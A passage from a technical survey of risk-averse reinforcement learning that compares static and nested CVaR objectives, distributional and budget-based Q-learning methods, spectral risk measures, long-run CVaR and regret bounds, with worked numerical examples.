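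These rules use only future rewards. Suppose that α = 0.75 and that half the time the learner gets 0 and the episode ends. Otherwise it gets 100 and then chooses between a sure 10 and an equal chance of 0 or 40.

| Choice | CVaR of the remaining reward | CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 | 10 | 36.7 |
| Gamble | 13.3 | 33.3 |

The rule picks the gamble, although the sure 10 is better for the whole return. The worst 75% of all trajectories contains every trajectory that ended at 0 and only half of the others. The right risk level at the choice is therefore 0.5, and the gamble's CVaR at that level is 0. More data or more quantiles would not help, because the learner's distributions are already exact.

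Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, combine quantile learning with CVaR by estimating the costs of safety violations separately and adding the CVaR of those costs to the training loss as a penalty. They claim a contraction for this method, but its objective is not the static CVaR of the return.

### Neither nested nor static

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that the cautious rule can miss either the nested or the static optimum, even when the optimal policy is stationary and Markov. The rule is therefore not a way to optimize nested risk, even though it and nested CVaR both prefer the gamble in the last example.

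Their two counterexamples share a gamble with two draws. For example, let α = 0.5, and suppose the first draw pays 100 with probability 0.4. If it fails, a second draw pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The gamble pays nothing with probability 0.36, so its static CVaR is 28. Its nested CVaR is 0 because each draw fails with probability 0.6, which is more than α.

In the first counterexample, the learner can take a sure 10 instead of the whole gamble. The sure 10 is better under nested CVaR, but the rule selects the gamble because the gamble's return distribution has a CVaR of 28.

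In the second counterexample, the sure 10 is available only in place of the second draw. The remaining gamble then has a CVaR of 0, so the rule selects the 10. This makes the whole return 10 with probability 0.6 and 100 otherwise, for a static CVaR of 10. Taking the second draw would have given a static CVaR of 28.

The rule fails because it evaluates an action by the whole distribution of what follows, as static CVaR does, but assumes that the learner will apply α afresh in each later state, as nested CVaR does.

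### Lim and Malik's operator

Lim and Malik's remedy keeps one return distribution per state and action but changes how the learner picks actions. The learner uses Stanko and Macek's running threshold and always takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. Lim and Malik also use the threshold in the learning target. Each stored transition therefore includes the threshold's value at the time, and the target uses the next action that minimizes the expected shortfall below the updated threshold.

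The supporting theory assumes that a unique optimal static CVaR policy exists and that it is stationary and Markov. If the learner already has this policy's return distributions, acting on the threshold reproduces the policy. If the thresholds used for learning in each state are ones the optimal policy meets there, the new operator also leaves the return distributions of the policy's own actions unchanged. A stronger condition extends this to all actions. But the right thresholds depend on the policy the learner is trying to find. Having the right fixed point also does not guarantee that learning converges to it, and Lim and Malik leave that question open.

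The earlier two-lottery example violates the assumption, since the best policy picks lottery A after a first reward of 0 and lottery B after a first reward of 100. The method still solves it, because the choice is the last step and the distributions of A and B do not depend on the threshold. Lim and Malik also observed convergence to some non-stationary optimal policies in small problems.

A longer version of the example has an extra step, in which nothing happens, between the first reward and the choice. The learner arrives in this intermediate state with a threshold of 100 half the time, when A is best, and with a threshold of 0 the other half, when B is best. It stores only one distribution for the state, which settles on an even mixture of A and B. The learner still acts correctly and achieves a CVaR of 25, but it estimates its CVaR at the start as 10, so it would decline the whole problem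 if offered a sure 15 instead.

### Experiments with the modified rule

Lim and Malik first used a chain of three decisions with γ = 0.9. Each decision is a choice between two normally distributed rewards, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best stationary policy always takes the riskier reward when α is above about 0.63. The standard rule switches to the safer reward in the last state once α falls below about 0.83, because it does not account for how independent risks partly cancel over three steps. The modified rule achieved a higher CVaR at every level tested, from 0.5 to 0.9.

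The second test was deciding when to exercise an American put option, which here gives its holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price within 100 days. The researchers fitted a price simulator to data from 2005 to 2015 for ten large US stocks, trained on simulated prices, and tested on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019. The modified rule did better than the standard and risk-neutral rules at various levels of α, most clearly at low ones. The real-price test used only ten episodes per policy, so each CVaR at α = 0.2 is computed from the two worst episodes, although the results are averaged over three policies for each of the ten stocks.

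Lim and Malik also trained implicit quantile networks on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps, with α = 0.25 and three random seeds. The modified rule gave more concentrated returns and a better CVaR overall than either the standard rule or risk-neutral learning. The standard rule is meant to improve CVaR, but it gave a worse CVaR than risk-neutral learning. They caution that longer training might change the results.

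### Distributional dynamic programming with a budget

Storing a separate distribution for each budget removes the need for an optimal Markov policy. Ávila Pires and co-authors develop a general theory for this setting, in which the learner maximizes a score of the distribution of its starting budget plus its return. They identify three conditions for a planner to optimize such a score by always taking the best next step.

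The first is indifference to mixtures. If one plan scores at least as well as another from every state and budget, it must also score at least as well when the starting state and budget are random. CVaR violates this requirement. In the example at α = 0.75, the gamble scores the same as the sure 10 in the branch that ends at 0 and higher in the branch that pays 100, but lower when the two branches are combined. The expected shortfall below a threshold satisfies the requirement because it is an ordinary expectation.

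The second condition is indifference to the discount factor: multiplying all returns by γ must not change their ranking. Expected shortfall satisfies this condition too, because it scales with the returns. Entropic risk fails it when γ is below 1, which is consistent with the earlier finding that its risk parameter has to change at every step.

These two conditions are sufficient over a finite horizon and also necessary. If either fails, then in some problems a planner that knows the optimal return distributions and acts greedily on them still behaves suboptimally.

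A guarantee holds for discounted problems without a final step under a third condition, which limits how much a small change in the distribution can change the score. Scoring by the probability of a positive return violates this condition. Suppose a learner can wait for a reward of 0 or quit for a reward of 1. Every plan that eventually quits has a positive return, so waiting one more step never seems to lower the score, and a greedy learner may wait forever. Whether the third condition is necessary is an open question.

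When all three conditions hold, the planner's score after n iterations is within a constant times γⁿ of the best achievable score. Ties can keep the distributions themselves from converging.

This theory covers CVaR through its primal form, with a grid search for the best starting budget. Ávila Pires and co-authors state a CVaR error of at most 4ε when both the shortfall error and the grid spacing are ε. For small α, however, a shortfall error of ε is too large to guarantee this bound, because the primal form divides the shortfall by α. For example, choosing an action that loses 100 with probability 0.01 over one that always returns 0 increases the expected shortfall by at most 1 but lowers the CVaR at α = 0.1 by 10.

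### A deep agent with a budget

The same researchers built a deep agent, DηN, by adding the budget as an input to a standard quantile network. In a four-by-four gridworld, one terminal cell gave a safe reward of 1, and another gave 3 but lay behind cells that subtracted 2 half the time. The researchers trained 30 agents and tested each at several values of α without retraining. The agents went to the safe cell at small α and took the risky route more often as α rose.

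Some runs ended with a return of zero, a poor result at any α. Errors in the learned distributions could make the search pick a starting budget at which every action appeared to have no shortfall. The agent then acted at random until its budget was so far below zero that no future reward could make up the difference.

In a harder test on the Atari game Pong, the agent aimed for a chosen discounted score instead of a high CVaR. For targets from −4 to 2, the average error was at most about 0.3. For a target of 4, the agent reached only 2.26, which the researchers attribute to too little relevant training data.

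They could not reproduce these results without "stock editing", which gives each replayed trajectory a new random starting budget and recomputes the later budgets. Stock editing works for the same reason that Muni and colleagues can update every budget from one transition. They also cut the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point scored after 25 seconds is discounted to 0.32 of its value, so later play has little effect on the discounted score.

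### Spectral risk measures

A learner that cares only about CVaR has no reason to improve outcomes above the tail. Spectral risk measures correct this by weighting all quantiles:

ρ_φ(Z) = ∫ φ(u) VaR_u(Z) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where the weights φ(u) are non-negative, never increase with u and integrate to one. Every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels and is therefore coherent. An even mixture of the mean and the CVaR at 0.2 gives lottery A a value of −12.5 and lottery B a value of 2.5.

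Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimize these measures with a static objective. Each CVaR in the mixture has its own threshold, so a single budget is not enough. They add the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor γᵗ to the state, rather than one budget per threshold. From these two numbers, the learner can compute how much reward it still needs to reach any threshold set at the start.

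Their algorithm, QR-SRM, alternates between two steps:

1. With the thresholds fixed, it learns the return distributions of the best policy.
2. It resets the thresholds to the quantiles of the learned distribution at the starting state.

For fixed thresholds, the first step converges to the best policy at a geometric rate. The second step never lowers the objective, so the objective values also converge, but possibly not to the best achievable value. With CVaR alone, the method can get stuck below the optimum, as Stanko and Macek's threshold rule can. Moghimi and Ku note that searching over all thresholds could find the optimum in principle, but they rule it out because it would take too much computation.

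The learned distributions also show how the learner's attitude to risk changes over time. For each CVaR in the mixture, the risk level in a later state is the probability that the remaining return is at or below the remaining threshold, with a correction if the return equals the threshold with positive probability. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the initial measure puts 70% of its weight on the CVaR at 0.4 and 30% on the CVaR at 0.8. After the first step, the levels become 0.5 and 0.87 in the state with the lower expected return, and 0.25 and 0.7 in the other. These levels come from Pflug and Pichler's decomposition, which Moghimi and Ku use only to explain a finished policy. They cite Hau and colleagues' refutation as the reason not to optimize with it.

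### Results for spectral measures

Moghimi and Ku compared QR-SRM with three quantile learners on a simulated market whose price tends to return to its average. One learner was risk-neutral, one used a budget for static CVaR, and one reapplied CVaR in each state. The table gives average results for the discounted return.

| Trained for | Method | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
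| Mean | QR-SRM | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| Mean | Risk-neutral | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | QR-SRM | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | Budget | 0.79 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | No budget | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | QR-SRM | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | Budget | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | No budget | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | QR-SRM | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

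At α = 0.5, the methods that track past rewards achieve about twice the CVaR of the one that does not. At α = 0.2, the method without a budget has the best average CVaR, by about one standard deviation, but its mean return is much lower. In theory, this method can miss the static optimum, but it does not have to. The mixed objective keeps most of the risk-neutral return and halves the loss in the worst 20% of runs.

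Results were less clear in a lunar lander simulation with wind. The QR-SRM policy trained for the mean had a CVaR of −8.1 at level 0.2, better than the −13.5 of the policy trained for CVaR at that level. The difference may be noise, since the standard deviations across seeds were about 15 to 17. Moghimi and Ku suggest that a learner trained only for CVaR also loses useful information by ignoring good outcomes. They report that the mixed objective improved both CVaRs with little effect on the mean.

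### Making the distribution the state

The methods so far store the distribution of future returns from each state. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, instead follow one distribution forwards from the start. At each time, F gives the joint probabilities of the current state and the reward collected so far. The planner chooses a decision rule π, which assigns an action to every such pair, and the transition probabilities then determine the next distribution T^π F. For a problem with N steps and an objective H, the recursion is

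J_N(F) = H(F) and J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(T^π F).

In the example at α = 0.75, F after the first step assigns probability 0.5 to having stopped with 0 and 0.5 to having 100 and facing the choice. The final distribution has a CVaR of 36.7 if the planner takes the sure 10 and 33.3 if it doesn't, so it takes the sure 10. It makes the right choice without a threshold because F includes the trajectories that have already ended.

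The recursion is exact for any objective that satisfies a mild continuity condition. It requires neither indifference to mixtures nor a search for the best threshold. Bäuerle and colleagues also show that an optimal policy needs only the time, the current state and the reward so far as inputs. For some objectives, the policy may have to be randomized.

When a task has no final step, an optimal policy exists if small changes in the return distribution have a limited effect on the objective, but that policy may not be stationary. One example has a single state, two actions with rewards of 0 and ½, and a discount factor of ½. The return can be any number between 0 and 1, and the sequence of actions gives its binary digits. To get a return of exactly √2/2, the learner has to choose actions in a sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern.

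The drawback is the size of the problem. With 20 cells and 100 possible reward totals, a single F has 2,000 probabilities, and the planner has to solve the recursion over all such distributions. It also needs the transition probabilities, so this is a planning method, not Q-learning. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis make the approach more practical when the goal is to match a target return distribution, by using gradient steps to train a neural network policy. They prove convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy, and their algorithm needs a differentiable model of the environment.

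### What the distribution adds to a budget

For optimizing static CVaR, a Q-function indexed by budget can provide everything that a full return distribution can. Ávila Pires and co-authors prove that a suitable reward turns every discounted objective covered by their theory into an ordinary expected return on the same augmented state. For the expected shortfall, their formula gives the same reward that Muni and colleagues use. A distribution without a budget adds little. Over a finite undiscounted horizon, distributional planning on the original state can optimize only linear and exponential functions of the return, according to work by Marthe and colleagues that Ávila Pires and co-authors cite.

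Combining distributional planning with a budget can optimize more goals in some finite-horizon problems. For example, when there is no discounting, it can optimize the goal that the return must never be negative. This goal scores 1 if the probability of a negative return is exactly zero and 0 otherwise, and no expected reward can express it.

The main practical benefit is that a designer can evaluate a policy in new ways after training. The stored distributions give the policy's mean return and its VaR and CVaR at every level, and they show how the risk level changes along a trajectory. A learner with several trained policies can also score each one under a new objective and follow the best one for its current state and budget. If the new objective meets the conditions above, this combined policy is at least as good as each original policy.

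Learning the whole distribution takes more memory and computation. The gridworld table of Muni and colleagues has 400,000 entries, and storing 100 quantiles in each would require 40 million numbers. Each update also compares every quantile in an entry with every target, which makes 10,000 comparisons for 100 quantiles. With function approximation, distributional methods can also estimate expected values less accurately than ordinary temporal-difference learning, according to a 2020 result by Bellemare and colleagues that Bäuerle and Vasileiadis cite.

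## Risk per step or risk of the whole return

Suppose a learner plays two independent rounds, each of which loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns 0, and α is 0.1. The total is −20 with probability 0.01, −10 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes contains all the probability at −20 and half the probability at −10, so static CVaR is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × (−10)) / 0.1 = −11. Nested CVaR is calculated by taking the CVaR of the second round, which is −10, adding it to the result of the first round and taking the CVaR again. This gives −20, even though the learner loses that much with probability only 0.01.

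The difference grows with the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Probability of the nested value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −10 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −11 | −20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −5 | −19.0 | −50 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | −10 | −28.5 | −100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | −100 | −155.1 | −1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

For independent rounds, nested CVaR is the sum of the separate CVaRs, so it falls by 10 with every round. It does not account for the good rounds that usually accompany a bad one. Static CVaR does, so its distance below the mean grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

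Static and nested CVaR can even have opposite signs. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) studies a chain in which every stage pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR of one, two, three and four stages is −1, −0.2, 0.42 and 0.88, while the nested CVaR is −1, −2, −3 and −4. Repeating this favourable gamble therefore raises its static CVaR but lowers its nested CVaR. This happens when α is below 0.2, because a single stage then has a negative CVaR. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people's extreme caution could come from judging a long problem one step at a time, and predict that encouraging a broader view would reduce it.

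### The case for the whole return

In the two-round game, the static value of −11 is the average total over the worst tenth of plays, and a user can check it by simulation. The nested value of −20 is not an average over the worst tenth of anything the user will observe. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, point out that a nested measure has no immediate relation to the measure applied at each step, even if every step uses the same one. Managers they talked to also felt that nesting could be overly conservative, since it takes extreme quantiles of extreme quantiles.

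Static risk is also easier to specify. Banks commonly calculate a 10-day VaR at the 1% level for a whole trading portfolio, whereas a nested objective needs a risk measure for every step.

Raising α at each step makes nested CVaR less pessimistic, but the right adjustment depends on the problem. To match a static CVaR at α = 0.1, the learner would need a per-step α of about 0.18 for two rounds, 0.35 for ten and 0.64 for a hundred. The nested value also depends on when the uncertainty resolves, so dividing time more finely can make a nested learner more cautious even if the environment is unchanged.

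### A plan the learner would abandon

The main argument for nested risk is that it avoids reversals. Suppose the learner can pay 5 after the first round to skip the second. At α = 0.1, its plans have the following static CVaRs.

| When the learner pays to skip | Static CVaR at the start |
|---|---|
| Never | −11 |
| Only after a good first round | −11 |
| Only after a first loss | −15 |
| Always | −15 |

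The best plans play the second round after a first loss. But a learner that recomputes CVaR after that loss values playing at −10 and skipping at −5, so it skips. It would also skip after a good first round. A learner that chose "never" at the start therefore abandons that plan whatever happens in the first round, and ends up with a static CVaR of −15.

A nested learner prefers to pay from the start, because paying has a nested value of −15 and playing has one of −20. It carries out this plan, although the plan is worse by the static measure. Iancu et al. report that critics regard reversals like the static learner's as typical of irrational behaviour.

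The static plan has a rationale. The worst tenth of trajectories are those with a first loss, so after such a loss every outcome of the second round counts in proportion to its true probability. The learner should therefore compare averages, and playing costs 1 on average while skipping costs 5. Critics can object that a past loss is a strange reason to disregard the risk of another.

The standard answer to the reversal is precommitment, in which the learner keeps to the plan that was best at the start. To do this, a program only has to keep its running budget. With a starting threshold of −10, a first loss leaves a threshold of 0. The expected shortfall below 0 is 1 if the learner plays and 5 if it skips, so it plays as planned.

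Precommitment makes the most sense when a task has a clear beginning and end, such as a single flight or course of treatment. A system that runs indefinitely has no natural starting point.

### One distortion budget or a new one at every step

The adversary behind static CVaR has one distortion budget of 1/α for the whole trajectory, while the adversary behind nested CVaR gets a new budget at every step. In the two-round game the budget is 10, and one optimal move for the static adversary is to make the first loss certain. This uses up the budget, so the second round keeps its true probabilities and the expected total is −10 − 1 = −11. The nested adversary has a new budget in the second round, so it makes that loss certain too.

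Iancu and his co-authors show that nested CVaR is not always more pessimistic than CVaR of the whole return. A survival problem from Gagne and Dayan's paper provides an example. The learner receives a reward of 1 if it survives a given number of steps, and each step ends the run with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Steps to survive | Expected reward | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
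|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.125 |

Static CVaR is lower here because its adversary can make up for lowering a trajectory's probability at one step by raising it more at the next. In the two-step problem, both adversaries raise the probability of failure at the first step from 0.05 to 0.5. This lowers the probability of survival from 0.95 to 0.5, multiplying it by about 0.53. On trajectories that survive, the static adversary can therefore multiply the next failure probability by 10/0.53, or about 19, and raise it to 0.95. The nested adversary can again multiply it by at most 10, which raises it only to 0.5.

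Gagne and Dayan describe the nested learner as overestimating the hazard. It treats a failure probability of h per step as h/α when h is below α, so its value shrinks by the same factor at every step, as under ordinary discounting. The static learner's discount factor changes between steps. Starting from α = 0.3 with three steps to go, its risk level falls to 0.26 and then 0.22 as it survives, and its discount factor falls from 0.83 to about 0.78. In these examples, nested CVaR penalizes losses that add up more heavily than static CVaR does, but is less harsh on a catastrophe that could strike at any step.

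### Bounds between the two

Xin and Shapiro bound how pessimistic nested CVaR can be. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems*, restate the bound for risk levels that may differ between steps. For rewards, nested CVaR with levels α₁, …, α_T is never below static CVaR at the product α₁ × … × α_T. In the two-round game the two are equal, since static CVaR at level 0.01 is also −20. But after many steps, the product is so small that the bound is close to the worst case.

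Iancu and his co-authors show that, in a two-step problem, applying CVaR at one step and the expectation at the other gives an upper bound on static CVaR. Applying CVaR at the first step and the worst case at the second gives a lower bound, but reversing that order does not guarantee one. In the two-round game, the upper bound is −11, which equals the static value, and the lower bound is −20.

They also identify the tightest time-consistent measure that never understates a static coherent risk. In their example, a coin comes up heads with a fixed probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, and the learner loses 100 if two tosses differ. Both probabilities make a mismatch 48% likely, so the static value is −48, which is better than a sure loss of 50. But after either result of the first toss, the adversary can choose the probability again and make a mismatch 60% likely, so the value becomes −60, which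 is worse than the sure loss. The tightest time-consistent measure lets the adversary choose separately at each toss from the start, so its value is −60 throughout. When the static measure is CVaR, the corresponding measure is a nested CVaR that becomes more cautious at later steps.

The coin example also suggests how a designer might choose between the adversaries. No coin with a fixed bias has an expected loss of 60 in this game, so an adversary that chooses a new bias at each toss exaggerates the danger. That adversary would be more realistic if the environment could change between steps, or if the designer had estimated each state's transition probabilities separately and could have made a different error in each. Wang and Chapman likewise hold that how best to assess risk depends on the application. They consider worst-case methods suitable when the designer can bound the disturbances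 with enough certainty and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

### Three routes past a lava pit

Gagne and Dayan compared how three learners behaved in a gridworld. Each learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal on the right, with a lava pit along the bottom row between them. Its moves are partly random, so it risks falling in if it takes a route close to the pit.

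At the same α, the nested learner was by far the most cautious. It went straight up to the top of the grid, across and down. The precommitted learner, which optimizes static CVaR, took a riskier route at first but stayed further from the pit near the end. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, because gamblers who are ahead often take more risks, whereas this learner became more careful after early luck. A third learner applied CVaR afresh to the remaining return at every step, like the cautious distributional rule described earlier. It was less cautious than the nested learner and did not become more careful late in the journey.

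The precommitted route may not be exactly optimal, because it was calculated with Chow and colleagues' flawed risk-level recursion. The flaw doesn't affect the values for the repeated gamble and the survival problem, which involve no choices. The gridworld results are simulations, and Gagne and Dayan propose using such tasks in future experiments to find out which objective best describes human choices.

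### The tail of a typical period

For systems that run indefinitely, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the reward of a single period after the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. At α = 0.1, this is the average reward in the worst tenth of periods. Under the paper's assumptions, it does not depend on the starting state, so a learner that re-evaluated its stationary policies later would rank them the same way, and the reversals described above do not arise.

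The objective ignores how losses accumulate. A machine that loses 10 in a tenth of all periods has a long-run CVaR of −10 whether the losses are independent or arrive in runs of about 100 periods. For the total over ten periods, however, static CVaR is −28.5 if the losses are independent and close to −100 if they arrive in these long runs. Wang and colleagues recommend the objective for controlling how often costly periods occur and how severe they are.

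For a fixed threshold, the primal form of CVaR turns this into an ordinary average-reward problem. The right threshold is the VaR of the long-run reward distribution, but that distribution changes whenever the policy does. The algorithm therefore learns a threshold v, a Q-table and a randomized policy together from one continuous trajectory. After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, it makes three updates:

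1. If r is at least v, the threshold rises by α times its step size. Otherwise it falls by 1 − α times its step size.
2. The entry Q(s,a) moves towards v − (1/α)(v − r)₊ + max_b Q(s′,b) − max_b Q(s₀,b), where s₀ is a fixed reference state. The learner keeps the result within a fixed range.
3. In every state, the policy shifts a little probability towards the action with the largest Q-value. Every action keeps a minimum probability, which slowly shrinks to zero.

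Switching to the greedy policy at once could change the reward distribution abruptly. Instead, the policy's step sizes shrink faster than the threshold's, so the threshold can adjust as the policy changes.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the threshold tends to zero with probability 1, even if the policy never stops changing. The Q-table's error relative to its own moving target also tends to zero with probability 1, although the learner tries some actions less and less often. Both results require continuous reward distributions and a system that mixes well under every policy. The Q-table theorem also requires a contraction, which holds only if the system spends more than half its time in the reference state under every stationary policy. Few systems with many states are likely to satisfy this condition.

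The guarantee for the policy is local. Suppose a deterministic policy has, in every state, an action that is strictly best according to its own Q-values. If the learner's policy comes close enough to this deterministic policy sufficiently late in training, it converges to that policy with probability 1, and no nearby policy has a higher CVaR. The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will come that close. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that RED, an earlier method by Rojas and Lee, provably learns the globally optimal CVaR, but only if the learner keeps updating all state-action pairs at comparable rates.

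A test with two states and two actions met all the conditions. In each of 30 runs of a million steps, the final greedy policy was the best of the four deterministic policies, with a CVaR of −0.73 at α = 0.1. The initial greedy policy had a CVaR of −2.21. The policy the learner followed, which still included exploration, averaged −0.81.

In a machine replacement problem with six levels of wear, the condition on the reference state narrowly fails, because under the policy that always replaces the machine, the most common state occurs only 49.6% of the time. The algorithm still came closer to the best CVaR on average than RED did, and its greedy policy changed less often.

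## How much experience the algorithms need, and learning beyond tables

Most theorems about risk-averse Q-learning guarantee only that the learner converges with probability 1 given unlimited experience. The table lists their guarantees for the main algorithms. "Standard" conditions are Watkins and Dayan's requirements on exploration and step sizes.

| Algorithm | Objective | Extra variable | Conditions | Limit | Rate |
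|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile Q-learning | Nested expectile | None | Standard | Exact | None |
| Risk-aware Q-learning | Nested CVaR | Threshold for each state-action pair | Standard, with an inner loop | Exact as stated, doubtful for a fixed loop length | Stated, but its condition fails for CVaR |
| CVaR Q-learning | Static CVaR | Risk level | No theorem | Unproved, and values can be too high | None |
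| Static CVaR Q-learning | Static CVaR | Budget | Standard | Exact for the rounded budgets | None |
| VaR Q-learning | Static VaR | Risk level | Standard, for every entry | Rounded and smoothed | None of practical use |
| EVaR Q-learning | Static EVaR | None, but one table per β | Standard, with errors inside preset limits | Within a chosen tolerance | None |
| Quantile temporal-difference learning | Return distribution | N quantiles per entry | Fixed policy | Approximate | None |

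Wang and Chapman add that model-free methods need a physical or simulated platform that can produce enough representative samples, which only some applications have. None of the theorems in the table establishes how many samples are enough for CVaR. Bounds on this number exist for static CVaR, but they apply to algorithms that estimate a model of the environment.

### Why a small α is expensive

When α = 0.05, only about 50 of 1,000 trajectories fall in the tail, and the other 950 give the learner little information about how bad the tail is.

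Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, while another gives 0 with probability 0.045 and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.05, their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. To tell them apart, the learner has to estimate the frequency of zeros to within about 0.005, and the standard error falls to 0.005 only after about 1,900 plays. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 give the same CVaR difference, and 100 plays are enough to detect it. In general, detecting a CVaR difference of ε takes on the order of 1/(αε²) samples.

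### Regret bounds for static CVaR

The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the total loss from not having known the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = sum over episodes k = 1 to K of [ best achievable CVaR − CVaR of policy π_k ],

where π_k is the policy the learner uses in episode k. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

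*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for CVaR. Before each episode, the learner estimates the transition and reward distributions from its counts of past observations. It then lowers each estimated transition probability by a margin of error and moves the difference to an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward. It plans in this optimistic model, with the reward collected so far as part of the state. The optimism makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the learner tries them and the margins shrink.

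Their theorem bounds the regret by √(S³AHK)/α. The factor 1/α appears because an error of ε in the estimated distribution function of the return can change the CVaR by up to ε/α. The theorem covers every objective that gives the quantiles bounded weights, including many spectral risk measures. It excludes VaR, which puts all its weight on a single quantile.

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun tightened this bound with an algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. Each episode has four steps:

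1. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from its counts.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the smallest expected shortfall for every state and budget. It subtracts a bonus from each estimate, and the bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often.
3. It picks the starting budget b that maximizes b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
4. It plays the episode, subtracting each reward from the budget.

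The learner does not have to explore different budgets, because the algorithm assumes that the reward distributions are known and the budget changes only through rewards. Muni and colleagues save experience in the same way, by updating every budget from one transition.

For any return distribution, the leading term of the regret is √(SAK)/α. Wang, Kallus and Sun also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(SAK/α) when α is below 0.5. Their proof uses pairs of payoffs that, like those in the example above, differ slightly in the probability of a zero. The payoffs are at the ends of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own final state, so the learner faces a single choice among a huge number of options. With four actions and ten steps, the tree has about 262,000 final states.

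At α = 0.05, the factor 1/α is 20, while the 1/√α in the lower bound is about 4.5. The difference comes from the variance of the shortfall. When the budget is close to the VaR, the shortfall is zero in most episodes, so its variance is at most about α and its standard deviation is at most about √α. Dividing the shortfall by α therefore gives a standard deviation of at most about 1/√α. An analysis that ignores this small variance gives the factor 1/α instead.

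To show that the learner's budget comes close to the VaR, Wang, Kallus and Sun had to assume that every relevant return distribution has a density above some positive minimum. Without such an assumption, a learner may never identify a quantile. For example, if fair coin flips are scored 0 or 1, the median of an odd number of flips is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many flips there are.

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the assumption without changing the algorithm. Rewards are non-negative, so a starting budget of 0 never produces a shortfall and scores exactly 0 in the algorithm's third step. The learner's chosen budget b must score at least as well, so its estimated shortfall is at most αb, and hence at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed its mean. The variance is therefore at most α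 plus the estimation error, whether or not b is near the VaR.

The leading term is now √(SAK/α) for every return distribution, matching the lower bound. However, Chen's bound has two further terms that still contain 1/α, and the leading term exceeds them only when K is above roughly S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, the larger threshold is about 26 billion episodes. Real learners may need far fewer, since the bound has to cover the worst possible environment. In the gridworld of Muni and colleagues, also with 20 cells and 4 actions, Q-learning settled after about 50,000 training iterations.

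A regret bound also limits only the total regret over all episodes, so it allows very poor early ones, and the bonuses steer the learner towards actions it has little data on. Wang, Kallus and Sun nevertheless describe low CVaR regret as a guarantee of safe exploration.

They also suggest a uniform mixture of the learner's K policies as a good final policy. This works if the learner draws one policy and keeps it, because its expected loss is then the regret divided by K. Drawing a new policy for every episode can be worse. For example, at α = 0.5, a sure return of 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.5, and so does a return that is 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. Choosing between the two with equal probability in each episode gives a CVaR of only 0.375.

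Both algorithms are model-based. They estimate the transition probabilities and plan again before each episode, whereas Q-learning updates its table directly from each transition. Their bounds therefore show how much experience the problem requires, not how much Q-learning would use. For static CVaR Q-learning, the final formula divides the table's value by α, so keeping the CVaR error to ε requires a table error of about αε. If the table's error shrinks like the error of a sample average, this takes on the order of 1/(α²ε²) samples. Reducing that to 1/(αε²) would require a proof that uses the small variance of the shortfall, as the proofs for the model-based algorithms do.

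### Nested risk over long horizons

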